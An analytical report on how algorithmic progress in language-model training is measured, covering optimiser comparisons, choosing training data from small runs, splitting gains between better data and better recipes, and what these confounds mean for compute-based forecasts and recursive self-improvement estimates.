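The remaining advantage shrank as models grew. Muon and SOAP were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon had no advantage on benchmarks, averaging 67.0% against AdamW's 67.2%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but Wen and colleagues didn't train a model of that size.

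Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found instead that Muon, SOAP and a related optimiser called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They set the learning rate and weight decay for each model size using rules derived from theory. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared as models grew.

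Tuning could explain the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues point out that loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute. At that rate, a difference in loss of only about 1.2% would be enough to lower the speed-up from 1.4× to 1.1×. Wen and colleagues chose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter runs by extrapolating from the best settings for smaller models. They confirmed with a full search that this worked for AdamW, to within 0.003 nats. If it worked less well for Muon, poor settings could have caused part of the decline in its speed-up.

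Other results also support a lasting gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) found nearly identical scaling exponents for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The interval accounts for noise in the fitted points but not for the possibility that one optimiser was better tuned. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute, a gain of 1.9×. For models of around a billion parameters, published estimates of Muon's gain range from 1.1× to almost 2×.

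Fair tuning can even change whether a method's measured benefit grows or shrinks with model size. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) studied a variant of the Muon optimizer with a different weight decay. Comparisons without proper tuning overstated the variant's benefit about tenfold, and this apparent benefit shrank as models grew. After tuning, the small benefit that remained grew with model size. But the largest model had only 94 million parameters, of which 15 million were active for each token, and the paper warns against extrapolating further.

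Comparing optimisers by pretraining loss alone can also lead to the wrong choice for models that will be trained further. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared models after further training on mathematics questions. Models pretrained with Muon started with a lower pretraining loss, but during the later training they forgot more of what they had learned. With enough pretraining text per parameter, AdamW's models performed better after the later training, and larger models needed less text per parameter for this to happen.

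*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) lists Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the very large models trained with Muon. This shows that Muon works at that scale, but measuring its gain over AdamW there would also require an otherwise identical training run with AdamW.

### Choosing training text from small runs

Developers also use small runs to choose training text. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. They judged performance mainly by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

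The ranking of the 25 corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two corpora would do better at the target size for about 80% of the 300 pairs. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a run at the target size. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes with scaling laws, but none gave better decisions for the same compute.

Accuracy depended strongly on the benchmark. Small runs could predict results on ARC Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the target run, but they did little better than chance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy also depended on how the small runs were scored. When the score was the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, over 80% of the researchers' choices were right with 0.01% of the target compute on several benchmarks, including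 MMLU and two coding tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports measures that improve on these results.

Training settings can change which corpus seems best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that corpus rankings from small models trained with standard learning rates only roughly matched those from larger models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

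These results are encouraging for developers but are weaker evidence about algorithmic progress. The target runs in *DataDecide* used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less than the 10^25 FLOP of the largest models in Ho and colleagues' calculations. Knowing which of two corpora is better also isn't enough to work out how much compute the better one saves.

### What a small study needs to report

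Supporting a claim about larger scales requires results from several model sizes, with thorough tuning at each. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings were tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. The method of counting parameters mattered little by comparison.

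Small models need more tuning because fewer settings suit them. Among random combinations of settings, 7.9% brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28.1% for a 134-million-parameter model. A researcher who tries four random combinations has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger one. The small model would need 16 tries to match that. Tuning every size equally thus tends to make small models look worse than they are, so loss seems to fall faster with scale than it does. Equal tuning can also favour transformers over LSTMs, because researchers know much less about good settings for LSTMs.

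With thorough tuning, experiments on small models alone can show how a method's value changes with model size. Lourie and colleagues compared placing a transformer's normalisation step before each layer's computation with placing it after, a choice that took the field years to settle. They found that placing it before works better as models grow, which matches current practice. They are more cautious about predicting exact losses, because small errors add up in an extrapolation.

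A study should report its scaling exponents with realistic uncertainty. Suppose two methods appear to have the same exponent of 0.050, but the newer one's is really 0.052. Its gain grows by a factor of about 1.4 when compute increases 10,000-fold. For LSTMs and transformers, Gundlach and colleagues give statistical intervals of at most ±0.001 for each exponent, but they consider tuning and differences in data more important sources of error. When they changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, their total gain of 3,360× ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

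The best way to check a prediction from small runs is to compare it with a larger run that the researchers left out of the fit. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small models alone can't show that results carry over to larger ones. It cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. That prediction covered only one method, but checking a compute-equivalent gain requires larger runs of both the old method and the new one.

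Even a moderately larger LSTM run, if well tuned, could help distinguish a transformer gain of about 2,000× at 2023 compute levels from one of about 140×. If the LSTM's reducible loss falls as a power law from its fitted value at 10^16 FLOP, its total loss at 10^19 FLOP should be about 3.97 with an exponent of 0.070 and about 3.84 with an exponent of 0.080. This difference of 0.13 nats is over 40 times the smallest improvement that Wen and colleagues counted when tuning their optimisers.

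## Experiments that separate better data from better models

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* varied the model recipe while keeping the training text fixed, and Magnusson and colleagues varied the text while keeping the recipe fixed. Dividing past progress between better text and better recipes requires varying both, as Patel and Han did in an experiment published in September 2026. They found that newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their finding that data mattered more is fairly believable for small models on simple question-answering tests, but it may not hold for large models or other tests.

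### Millidge's argument

Millidge argued in 2025 that forecasters should count data as a source of progress separate from compute and algorithms, and that data explains most of what they call algorithmic progress. On this view, few purely algorithmic changes have had a large effect. The main exceptions are mid-training (a late stage of pretraining on carefully chosen text) and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, though both depend heavily on data.

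Millidge's main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two have almost the same architecture and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better, which Millidge attributes almost entirely to a larger and better-targeted dataset. Millidge also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would have done much worse if OpenAI had trained it on GPT-3's text. Nobody released such a model, so the text's contribution is unknown. Another sign of data's importance is that Scale AI and Surge AI each earn around $1 billion a year, mostly, as far as Millidge can tell, from labelling data for large AI companies.

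None of these examples isolates the quality of the text. A model that trains on more text also uses more compute, so part of Qwen3's advantage may come from scale. Revenue measures how much developers spend on data rather than how much they gain from it, and some of that spending goes to post-training, which the perplexity estimates exclude. Millidge admits that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. Millidge proposes testing it by using training recipes from 2022 and 2025 on text from each of those years, with the same compute, and would bet heavily that the change in text matters more than the change in recipe.

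Millidge uses "better" data to mean text that suits the tasks people want models to do or, more cynically, the benchmarks. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 than Qwen3 could, but nobody tests that. Some of this progress in data is therefore, by definition, a closer fit to the benchmarks.

Anson Ho partly agrees with the argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho observes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than methods that only help at scale. Ho gives little weight to the 2024 regression's finding that most progress came from better use of data, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed the progress to parameters instead.

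### The objections

Online discussion of Millidge's argument focused largely on the study by Gundlach and colleagues. One participant cited it as support, but accepted the correction when others replied that it suggested the opposite. The study's first version attributed 6,930× of the 22,000× gain to algorithms alone, which left a factor of only 3.18 for everything else. On a naive reading, better text contributed at most about a threefold gain over eleven years.

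Fogelson, a co-author of the study, replied that it doesn't attribute the remaining gap to data or try to explain capabilities in general. The study measures loss, whose relation to task performance is poorly understood. Fogelson thinks many specific innovations led to many specific improvements, which are hard to measure in the same unit.

The threefold limit was never firm. In the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, changing the gap between the scaling exponents by 25% can move the remainder anywhere from 0.6 to 45.

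Better data probably had more than a little influence on the 22,000× figure itself, since just switching from CC-100 to the Pile lowered the loss on WikiText by as much as several years of measured progress did. One participant suggested that the influence was small, because the figure comes from loss rather than from tasks.

Another respondent accepted Millidge's claim but argued that progress from data is as real as progress from algorithms, because developers can keep finding skills their models lack and producing data to teach those skills.

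### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han's experiment closely resembles the one that Millidge proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, whose developers released its code, data and training logs. Over this period, developers changed the optimiser, the encoding of word order, the normalisation, the activation functions and the parameter initialisation.

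The earliest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which its developers filtered from a far larger web crawl using a classifier, a small model trained to predict which text would improve a language model.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch with five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and picked the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokeniser, a context of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. They tuned the peak learning rate at five combinations of model size and training length, then fitted a rule to set it for the other runs. For OLMo 2 they used the settings its developers had published for small models.

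The experiment couldn't use loss to compare the corpora, because each corpus has its own irreducible loss and any shared test text would favour the corpus it most resembled. It instead used the average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

To calculate a gain, they took the score that the older recipe or corpus reached with a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it. The table shows the gains over six years at 10^19 FLOP. The joint gain and the doubling times follow from the yearly rates.

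| Change | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45 to 1.57) | 20 months |
| Newer recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19 to 1.29) | 39 months |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) | 18 months |

Patel and Han say that data brought 3.24 times as much gain as recipes, which is 12.0 divided by 3.7. Because the gains multiply, logarithms are a fairer way to split the credit. The natural logarithms of 12.0 and 3.7 are 2.48 and 1.31, so data accounts for about two thirds of their sum.

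The recipe estimate is probably less certain than its interval suggests. Patel and Han say the intervals leave out much of the uncertainty from limited tuning. The test scores also add noise. At 10^19 FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored lower on OLMES than the older GPT-2 recipe, even though it had the lower loss when both trained on the same corpus. Loss can be used to compare recipes, though not corpora, and would have given a more precise estimate of the recipes' half of the gain.

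### Why the joint gain is smaller than the product

If the two gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus would be 44 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus (12.0 × 3.7). The joint rate of 1.57× per year gives only a 15-fold gain over six years. The lower figure is the better guide to total progress because it compares the two pairs directly.

The order of the changes then affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose both separate gains start from the 2019 pair. Adopting the new corpus first gives a 12× gain, and the new recipe then gives only another 1.25×. Adopting the new recipe first gives 3.7×, and the new corpus then gives another 4×. Averaging the logarithms over both orders, as Ho and colleagues did with Shapley values, attributes about 72% of the progress to data and 28% to recipes.

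Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two gains as mostly independent. Their evidence is a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, with one training run for each. They fitted the formula

score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

and found that it explained 88% of the variance in OLMES scores. This shows that improvements in test scores roughly add up at one level of compute. It doesn't follow that the compute-equivalent gains multiply.

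As an invented example, suppose that at one compute budget a new corpus adds 4 points to the score, a new recipe adds 2, and the two together add 6. The effects on the score are then additive. If every combination gains 4 points from each tenfold increase in compute, the corpus cuts the compute needed to match the original score by 10×, the recipe by 3.2× and both by 32×, so the separate reductions multiply. But if the new recipe on the new corpus gains 5 points from each tenfold increase, it also loses 5 points with each tenfold cut, and the joint reduction is only 10^(6/5), or about 16×. A grid at a single budget can't distinguish these cases.

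The unexplained 12% of the variance could matter too. If the corpora explained 70% and the recipes 18%, the remainder would be two thirds as large as the effect of the recipes. Some of it is certainly noise. But the joint gain depends on one combination, the newest recipe with the newest corpus, and the formula could overestimate that one even if it fits the others well.

### What would change at larger scale

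Even together, the gains Patel and Han measured are much slower than the 2.8× per year implied by the eight-month estimate. One reason is that they started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their measurements exclude the largest architectural change in the record. They also left out better tokenisers, synthetic data and methods that speed up training or inference without reducing the number of operations.

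The largest compute budget in the experiment is a millionth of the 10^25 FLOP that Ho and colleagues assumed for the largest models. Many recipe changes since 2019 were meant for large runs. Some keep training stable as models grow, while others, such as mixture of experts and FlashAttention, make large models or long contexts practical. Patel and Han think model research helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, which a small experiment can't measure. The 3.7× figure therefore probably understates how much newer recipes help leading developers.

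Filtering, by contrast, may help small models more. They have little capacity, so learning from useless text costs them more, whereas a large model may benefit from nearly everything. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides evidence from more than 500 models. Its researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), and kept only the highest-ranked part of the corpus. The best percentage of tokens to keep rose with training compute C:

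best percentage = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

The formula gives the best percentage of data to keep as about 2% at Patel and Han's 10^19 FLOP and 22% at 10^23. Extrapolated to 10^25, it gives 71%, so filtering would remove much less of the data. However, the best percentage rose far more slowly when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

Filtering still helped in the largest runs. With 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, BETR raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 56.0 to 62.3, and with 1.4 trillion tokens, from 63.3 to 66.5. The gain fell by about half, but this may be partly because higher scores are harder to raise, so the saving in compute did not necessarily halve.

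Strict filters leave little text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC, one of the two collections in the BETR experiments, contains only 630 billion tokens. A developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat it about 24 times, and text becomes less useful when repeated.

Better data could also become more valuable with scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite theoretical work in which data properties determine the scaling exponent, and a study in which discarding data in the right way made the loss fall exponentially instead of as a power law. They add that most corpora differ only moderately in practice. It is unclear whether the 12× gain would shrink or grow in a large run, but there is clearer reason to expect gains to shrink when they come from the kind of strict filtering that suits small models.

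### What the tests reward

The measured gain from training on the Pile depends strongly on the test. The Pile gave the lowest perplexity on WikiText in Gao and colleagues' comparison, but did much worse than the older and smaller OpenWebText in Patel and Han's experiment. Its specialised sources, such as scientific papers, code and patents, probably do little to help a small model answer easy questions in English. Patel and Han also had to extrapolate to estimate the Pile's gain, and they expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scales because it is much bigger.

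BETR can select text that resembles any chosen source, so it can be used to test this explanation. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens.

| Text selected for its similarity to | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 56.0 |
| Code from GitHub | 52.3 |
| Scientific papers | 52.6 |
| English Wikipedia | 55.9 |
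| Reddit explanations and chatbot-style answers | 60.2 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9 |
| The ten benchmarks themselves | 62.3 |

Text resembling code or scientific papers lowered the scores, which supports Patel and Han's explanation. Text resembling Wikipedia made no difference, although training on it improves results on the perplexity benchmarks. A corpus could therefore produce a large gain in the historical perplexity results but none on question-answering tests, or the reverse.

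The gains also differ widely between tests of the same general kind. On Nemotron-CC, matching BETR without filtering would take 10.4× as much compute for ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions), 5.2× for MMLU, and only 1.8× for WinoGrande (the test of common sense). The researchers suggest that filtering helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. Patel and Han's 12× must therefore depend on the mix of tests in OLMES, and a different mix could give a much larger or smaller figure.

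Leaked answers don't explain these gains. The researchers selected text using only the benchmarks' training questions. Using the test questions instead raised the average score by just 0.1 points, and removing passages that overlapped with the tests lowered it by 0.2 points. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions.

Models trained on text selected for the ten benchmarks scored 44.2 on the 39 others, compared with 46.4 for models trained on text selected for those 39. Selecting web pages to suit particular benchmarks is close to training on the test task. Developers of ordinary quality filters do something similar, less directly, when they keep whichever filter gives the best benchmark results.

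### DataComp-LM

DataComp-LM, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, tests data at a larger scale than Patel and Han did, but keeps the training recipe fixed. Researchers compete by filtering or mixing text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, then use standard recipes to train models of 412 million to 7 billion parameters and evaluate them on 53 tests.

To build their own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, the organisers trained a simple classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from popular Reddit explanations and answers written for training chatbots. They then kept the 10% of pages that it rated most similar to those explanations and answers. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li and colleagues claim a tenfold efficiency gain for this corpus, while most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP.

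The tenfold gain is close to Patel and Han's 12×, even though the largest of these runs used a thousand times more compute than theirs. The similarity makes it less likely that large data gains occur only in tiny models. It is weak evidence that the gains extend beyond benchmarks, because Li and colleagues chose the classifier's examples by testing candidates against benchmarks.

The classifier may account for only part of the tenfold gain. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that BETR had a gain of 4.7× over unfiltered text and 1.8× over the DataComp-LM classifier applied to the same collection, which implies a gain of about 2.6× for the classifier. The "unfiltered" text had already gone through basic cleaning, so the rest of the tenfold gain may come from that cleaning or from comparison with a weaker corpus.

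The measured gain from better data can also depend on the choice of tests. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations*, an informal analysis of models with 1 billion parameters, found that OLMES scores seemed much less sensitive to a change of training text than the main DataComp-LM scores. Patel and Han didn't necessarily underestimate the data gain, because if OLMES scores also respond less to extra compute, the same small difference in score is equivalent to a larger reduction in compute.

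The eight-month estimate covers models up to 2023, so DCLM-Baseline, released in 2024, and UltraFineWeb, released in 2025, could not have contributed to it. The threefold spread among older corpora is more relevant. If web corpora had improved by that full factor between 2019 and 2023, the gain would have been about 1.3× per year. Millidge's claim, which mainly concerns the few years before 2025, is therefore more plausible for recent models than for the whole period since 2012.

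### More text, cleaner text or text closer to the test

Patel and Han's experiment excludes almost all of the benefit of more text. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply without repetition, so the later corpora gained no advantage from their size. For a run with GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, a developer would have had to repeat OpenWebText 33 times, so a larger corpus would have been valuable even if its quality were no better. The perplexity regression includes larger datasets, but it counts them as scale rather than as progress. Experiments that limit the amount of distinct text, like those of Muennighoff and colleagues, are the right way to measure the benefit of more text.

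The 12× gain and DataComp-LM's tenfold gain instead combine two other benefits. Removing duplicates, spam and garbled pages should help a model on almost any test. Selecting pages that resemble explanations or exam questions helps mainly on tests of that kind. Both experiments changed whole corpora, so neither can show how much each benefit contributed.

BETR comes closest to separating the benefit of generally better text from the benefit of text selected to suit the tests, because it used the same selection method with different target benchmarks. With 1.4 trillion training tokens, selecting text for the ten tested benchmarks raised their average score by 3.2 points on one collection of web text and 2.6 on the other. Selecting text for the 39 other benchmarks raised the same average by 1.7 points, so between half and two thirds of the improvement did not require targeting the tests that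 measured it. This share is probably an upper limit on the benefit of generally better text, since the 39 benchmarks also consist largely of questions and tasks. Scoring Patel and Han's models on tests that played no part in building any of the corpora would show how much of their 12× gain is general.

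## What the confounds do to forecasts

Forecasters often predict AI capabilities from effective compute, so they have to assume a rate of efficiency growth. Many assume a fixed yearly rate that doesn't depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite two examples from 2025: the scenario *AI 2027* and GATE, an economic model of AI automation.

The assumed rate of software progress can move a forecast by many years. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, a prominent forecast of when developers will build human-level AI, originally gave a median date of around 2050. In Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress, Anson Ho relays Scott Alexander's criticism that this date may have been over a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Ho's best guess is that software progress is 10× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Over five years, the low end of that interval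 gives a 32-fold gain and the high end gives about a 300-million-fold gain.

Even a precise estimate of the past rate may not predict the future rate. If the gains came partly from larger training runs or better text, the rate will change when the supply of compute or text changes.

### If compute growth slows

Suppose the efficiency gain over some older method is proportional to the square root of training compute. If compute grows 4.1× per year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use, efficiency appears to double every year (√4.1 ≈ 2.0), even if nobody invents anything. If compute growth slows to 1.5× per year, efficiency growth slows to about 1.22× (√1.5). A forecaster who treated the doubling as a function of time rather than compute would still expect 2×.

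| | Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slowdown | 4.1× | 2.0× | 8.3× |
| After, if efficiency depends on compute | 1.5× | 1.22× | 1.8× |
| After, if efficiency depends on time | 1.5× | 2.0× | 3.0× |

Five years into the slowdown, the two forecasts of effective compute differ by a factor of about 12.

All these growth rates depend on the reference algorithm. Measured against the method developers already use, efficiency doesn't grow, and effective compute grows 4.1× per year before the slowdown and 1.5× after it. On a logarithmic scale, growth in effective compute falls to 29% of its earlier rate with either reference, so the implied slowdown in performance is the same. In the time-driven forecast, it falls only to 52%.

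The experiments also suggest a smaller exponent than the square root's 0.5. Gundlach and colleagues' results for LSTMs and transformers imply about 0.34, with which efficiency growth would fall from 1.6× to 1.15× per year. Larger runs can't explain all progress, since Patel and Han measured gains of 1.57× per year at a constant 10^19 FLOP.

Gains at constant training compute might slow down too, because researchers need compute to find them. Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast on this link, using a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

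dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is efficiency and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate. Halving the growth of both then halves the growth of efficiency and of the time horizon. When they added human researchers to the model and let staff numbers keep growing, halving compute growth still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

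Under OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model forecasts that AI will first complete month-long software tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth. The delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish, as the data for Llama and Qwen weakly suggest. In that case, the milestone for week-long tasks is delayed by seven years rather than two.

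The evidence for the model is thin, however. Compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which would also have happened if efficiency had simply improved with time. The causal link comes from the equation, which Whitfill and colleagues chose partly for simplicity. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicts a milder effect, in which limits on compute slow the trend somewhat and more investment in algorithms makes up part of the difference. Some delay is more plausible than any specific estimate of its length.

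### Automated research without larger training runs

Whitfill and colleagues' main model also assumes that AI systems won't speed up progress by doing the research themselves. Other forecasters think such automated research could start a "software intelligence explosion", in which better AI finds better algorithms, which make the AI better still. Most models of this use a number r, the returns to research, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. When r is above 1, each round of improvement speeds up the next. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above it.

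Ho sees two errors in these estimates, one that would make r too low and one that would make it too high. The estimates use an efficiency growth rate of 3× per year, and a rate of 10× would raise r. Ho says r would rise several-fold, but r is a ratio of growth rates, so going from 3× to 10× only about doubles it (ln 10/ln 3 ≈ 2.1). The models also leave out training compute as a source of efficiency gains. If the transformer's advantage grew because training runs grew, the estimates count gains from compute as gains from research, and r is too high. In that case, AI researchers with a fixed training budget could not repeat the historical rate of efficiency growth.

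They might still get around the limit by finding a method that scales far better than the transformer, or many small improvements that help at any scale. Ho suspects both are hard to find, since otherwise human researchers would probably have found them. Testing is another obstacle, and Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year.

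Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how strong the feedback is. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the Rosetta Stone method to combine many benchmarks. They inferred from the relationship between compute and ECI that 15% more efficiency adds about one point. They assumed that efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, so that 15% more effort yields 15% more efficiency. Progress would therefore accelerate without extra people or compute if each additional ECI point made AI research at least 15% more productive.

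Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, and Claude models had improved by 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

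Whether 9% is enough depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The tripling of efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The table shows the threshold for other rates, with everything else in the calculation unchanged.

| Efficiency growth per year | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 42% |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 15% |
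| 10× (Ho's 2026 guess) | 7% |

The 9% estimate would mean that self-sustaining acceleration had already begun if the rate were 10×, but that it was still far off if the rate were 1.5×. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise all three thresholds. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

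The calculation also treats efficiency and training compute as interchangeable, which is wrong if gains depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Beyond that point, even a huge algorithmic advance does nothing until someone trains a larger model.

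They also suggest how this problem might be avoided. Perhaps researchers found methods that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs. With a fixed amount of compute, human or AI researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of it. As some support for this, Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× per year. Larger training runs can't explain the fall, because the target is modest and fixed. But faster hardware and better use of chips may have contributed to it, as well as methods that need fewer operations.

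AI agents aren't yet very good at finding such savings. METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each further 1% improvement. After more than $10,000 of agent runs, METR estimated that people become more cost-effective than agents at a budget somewhere between zero and $3,000. The agents found some improvements cheaply and then levelled off. These are preliminary results on a single task, but the task suits automation well because it has a clear score and short experiments.

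Finding better training text may be easier to automate than finding new architectures. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements of this kind by training models on different text and comparing the results. Small runs show fairly reliably which of two corpora is better, so these comparisons needn't use much compute. However, a system that selects text by benchmark score will also pick text that merely resembles the benchmarks, and measured efficiency could then rise much faster than general ability.

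AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They thought AI could get more from the same compute by designing better experiments, running them at smaller scales or generating better synthetic data. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2× to 20×.

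### Whether developers with little compute catch up

If the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, developers with little compute should eventually match today's best models. If it falls 10× per year, a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's compute would need two years. At the ends of Ho's interval, the same developer would need 6.6 years (at 2× per year) or 1.2 years (at 50× per year).

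This reasoning fails if the gains are smaller at the follower's scale. Suppose a new method is 100 times as efficient as today's at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and its gain grows as compute to the power 0.34. At 10^23 FLOP, the gain is only about 21. A follower with that budget would match a current model trained with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, not one trained with 10^25. Historically, the gains may have differed much more between small and large scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved efficiency thousands-fold at the frontier but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the 32-fold gain in hardware that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

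Followers have their own advantage because they can train on the leading models' output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether this could make up for having a tenth of the compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The savings vary widely between tests. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the pretraining compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Smaller students also lost much more on one test than on the other:

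| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A forecast based only on the MATH benchmark would overstate the effect, because a tiny model can nearly match the frontier there. Leading developers can also limit distillation by restricting access to their best models, and distilling a leader's model does little to help a follower overtake it.

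Better public text is more clearly useful to developers who are trying to catch up, because strict filtering seems to help small models most and anyone can download the filtered corpora. A developer with little compute may therefore catch up quickly on the skills that distillation and filtering target, but slowly on other skills.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But the leading Chinese developers were increasing their own compute throughout that period, so we can't infer much from the lag about a developer whose compute stays small.

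### The future supply of text

Progress from better text could end if developers use up the supply. Filtering can only pick the best parts of what people have already written, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably a one-time gain. They think data for post-training has more room to grow, especially practice environments for reinforcement learning, which AI systems could help build. Forecasts that give data its own term, as Millidge proposed, can account for this difference.

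Cunningham and colleagues also cite a more optimistic argument, that a shortage of text need not hold capabilities back because most past progress came from better use of data. This argument is weak because it relies on the least certain part of Ho and colleagues' 2024 regression.

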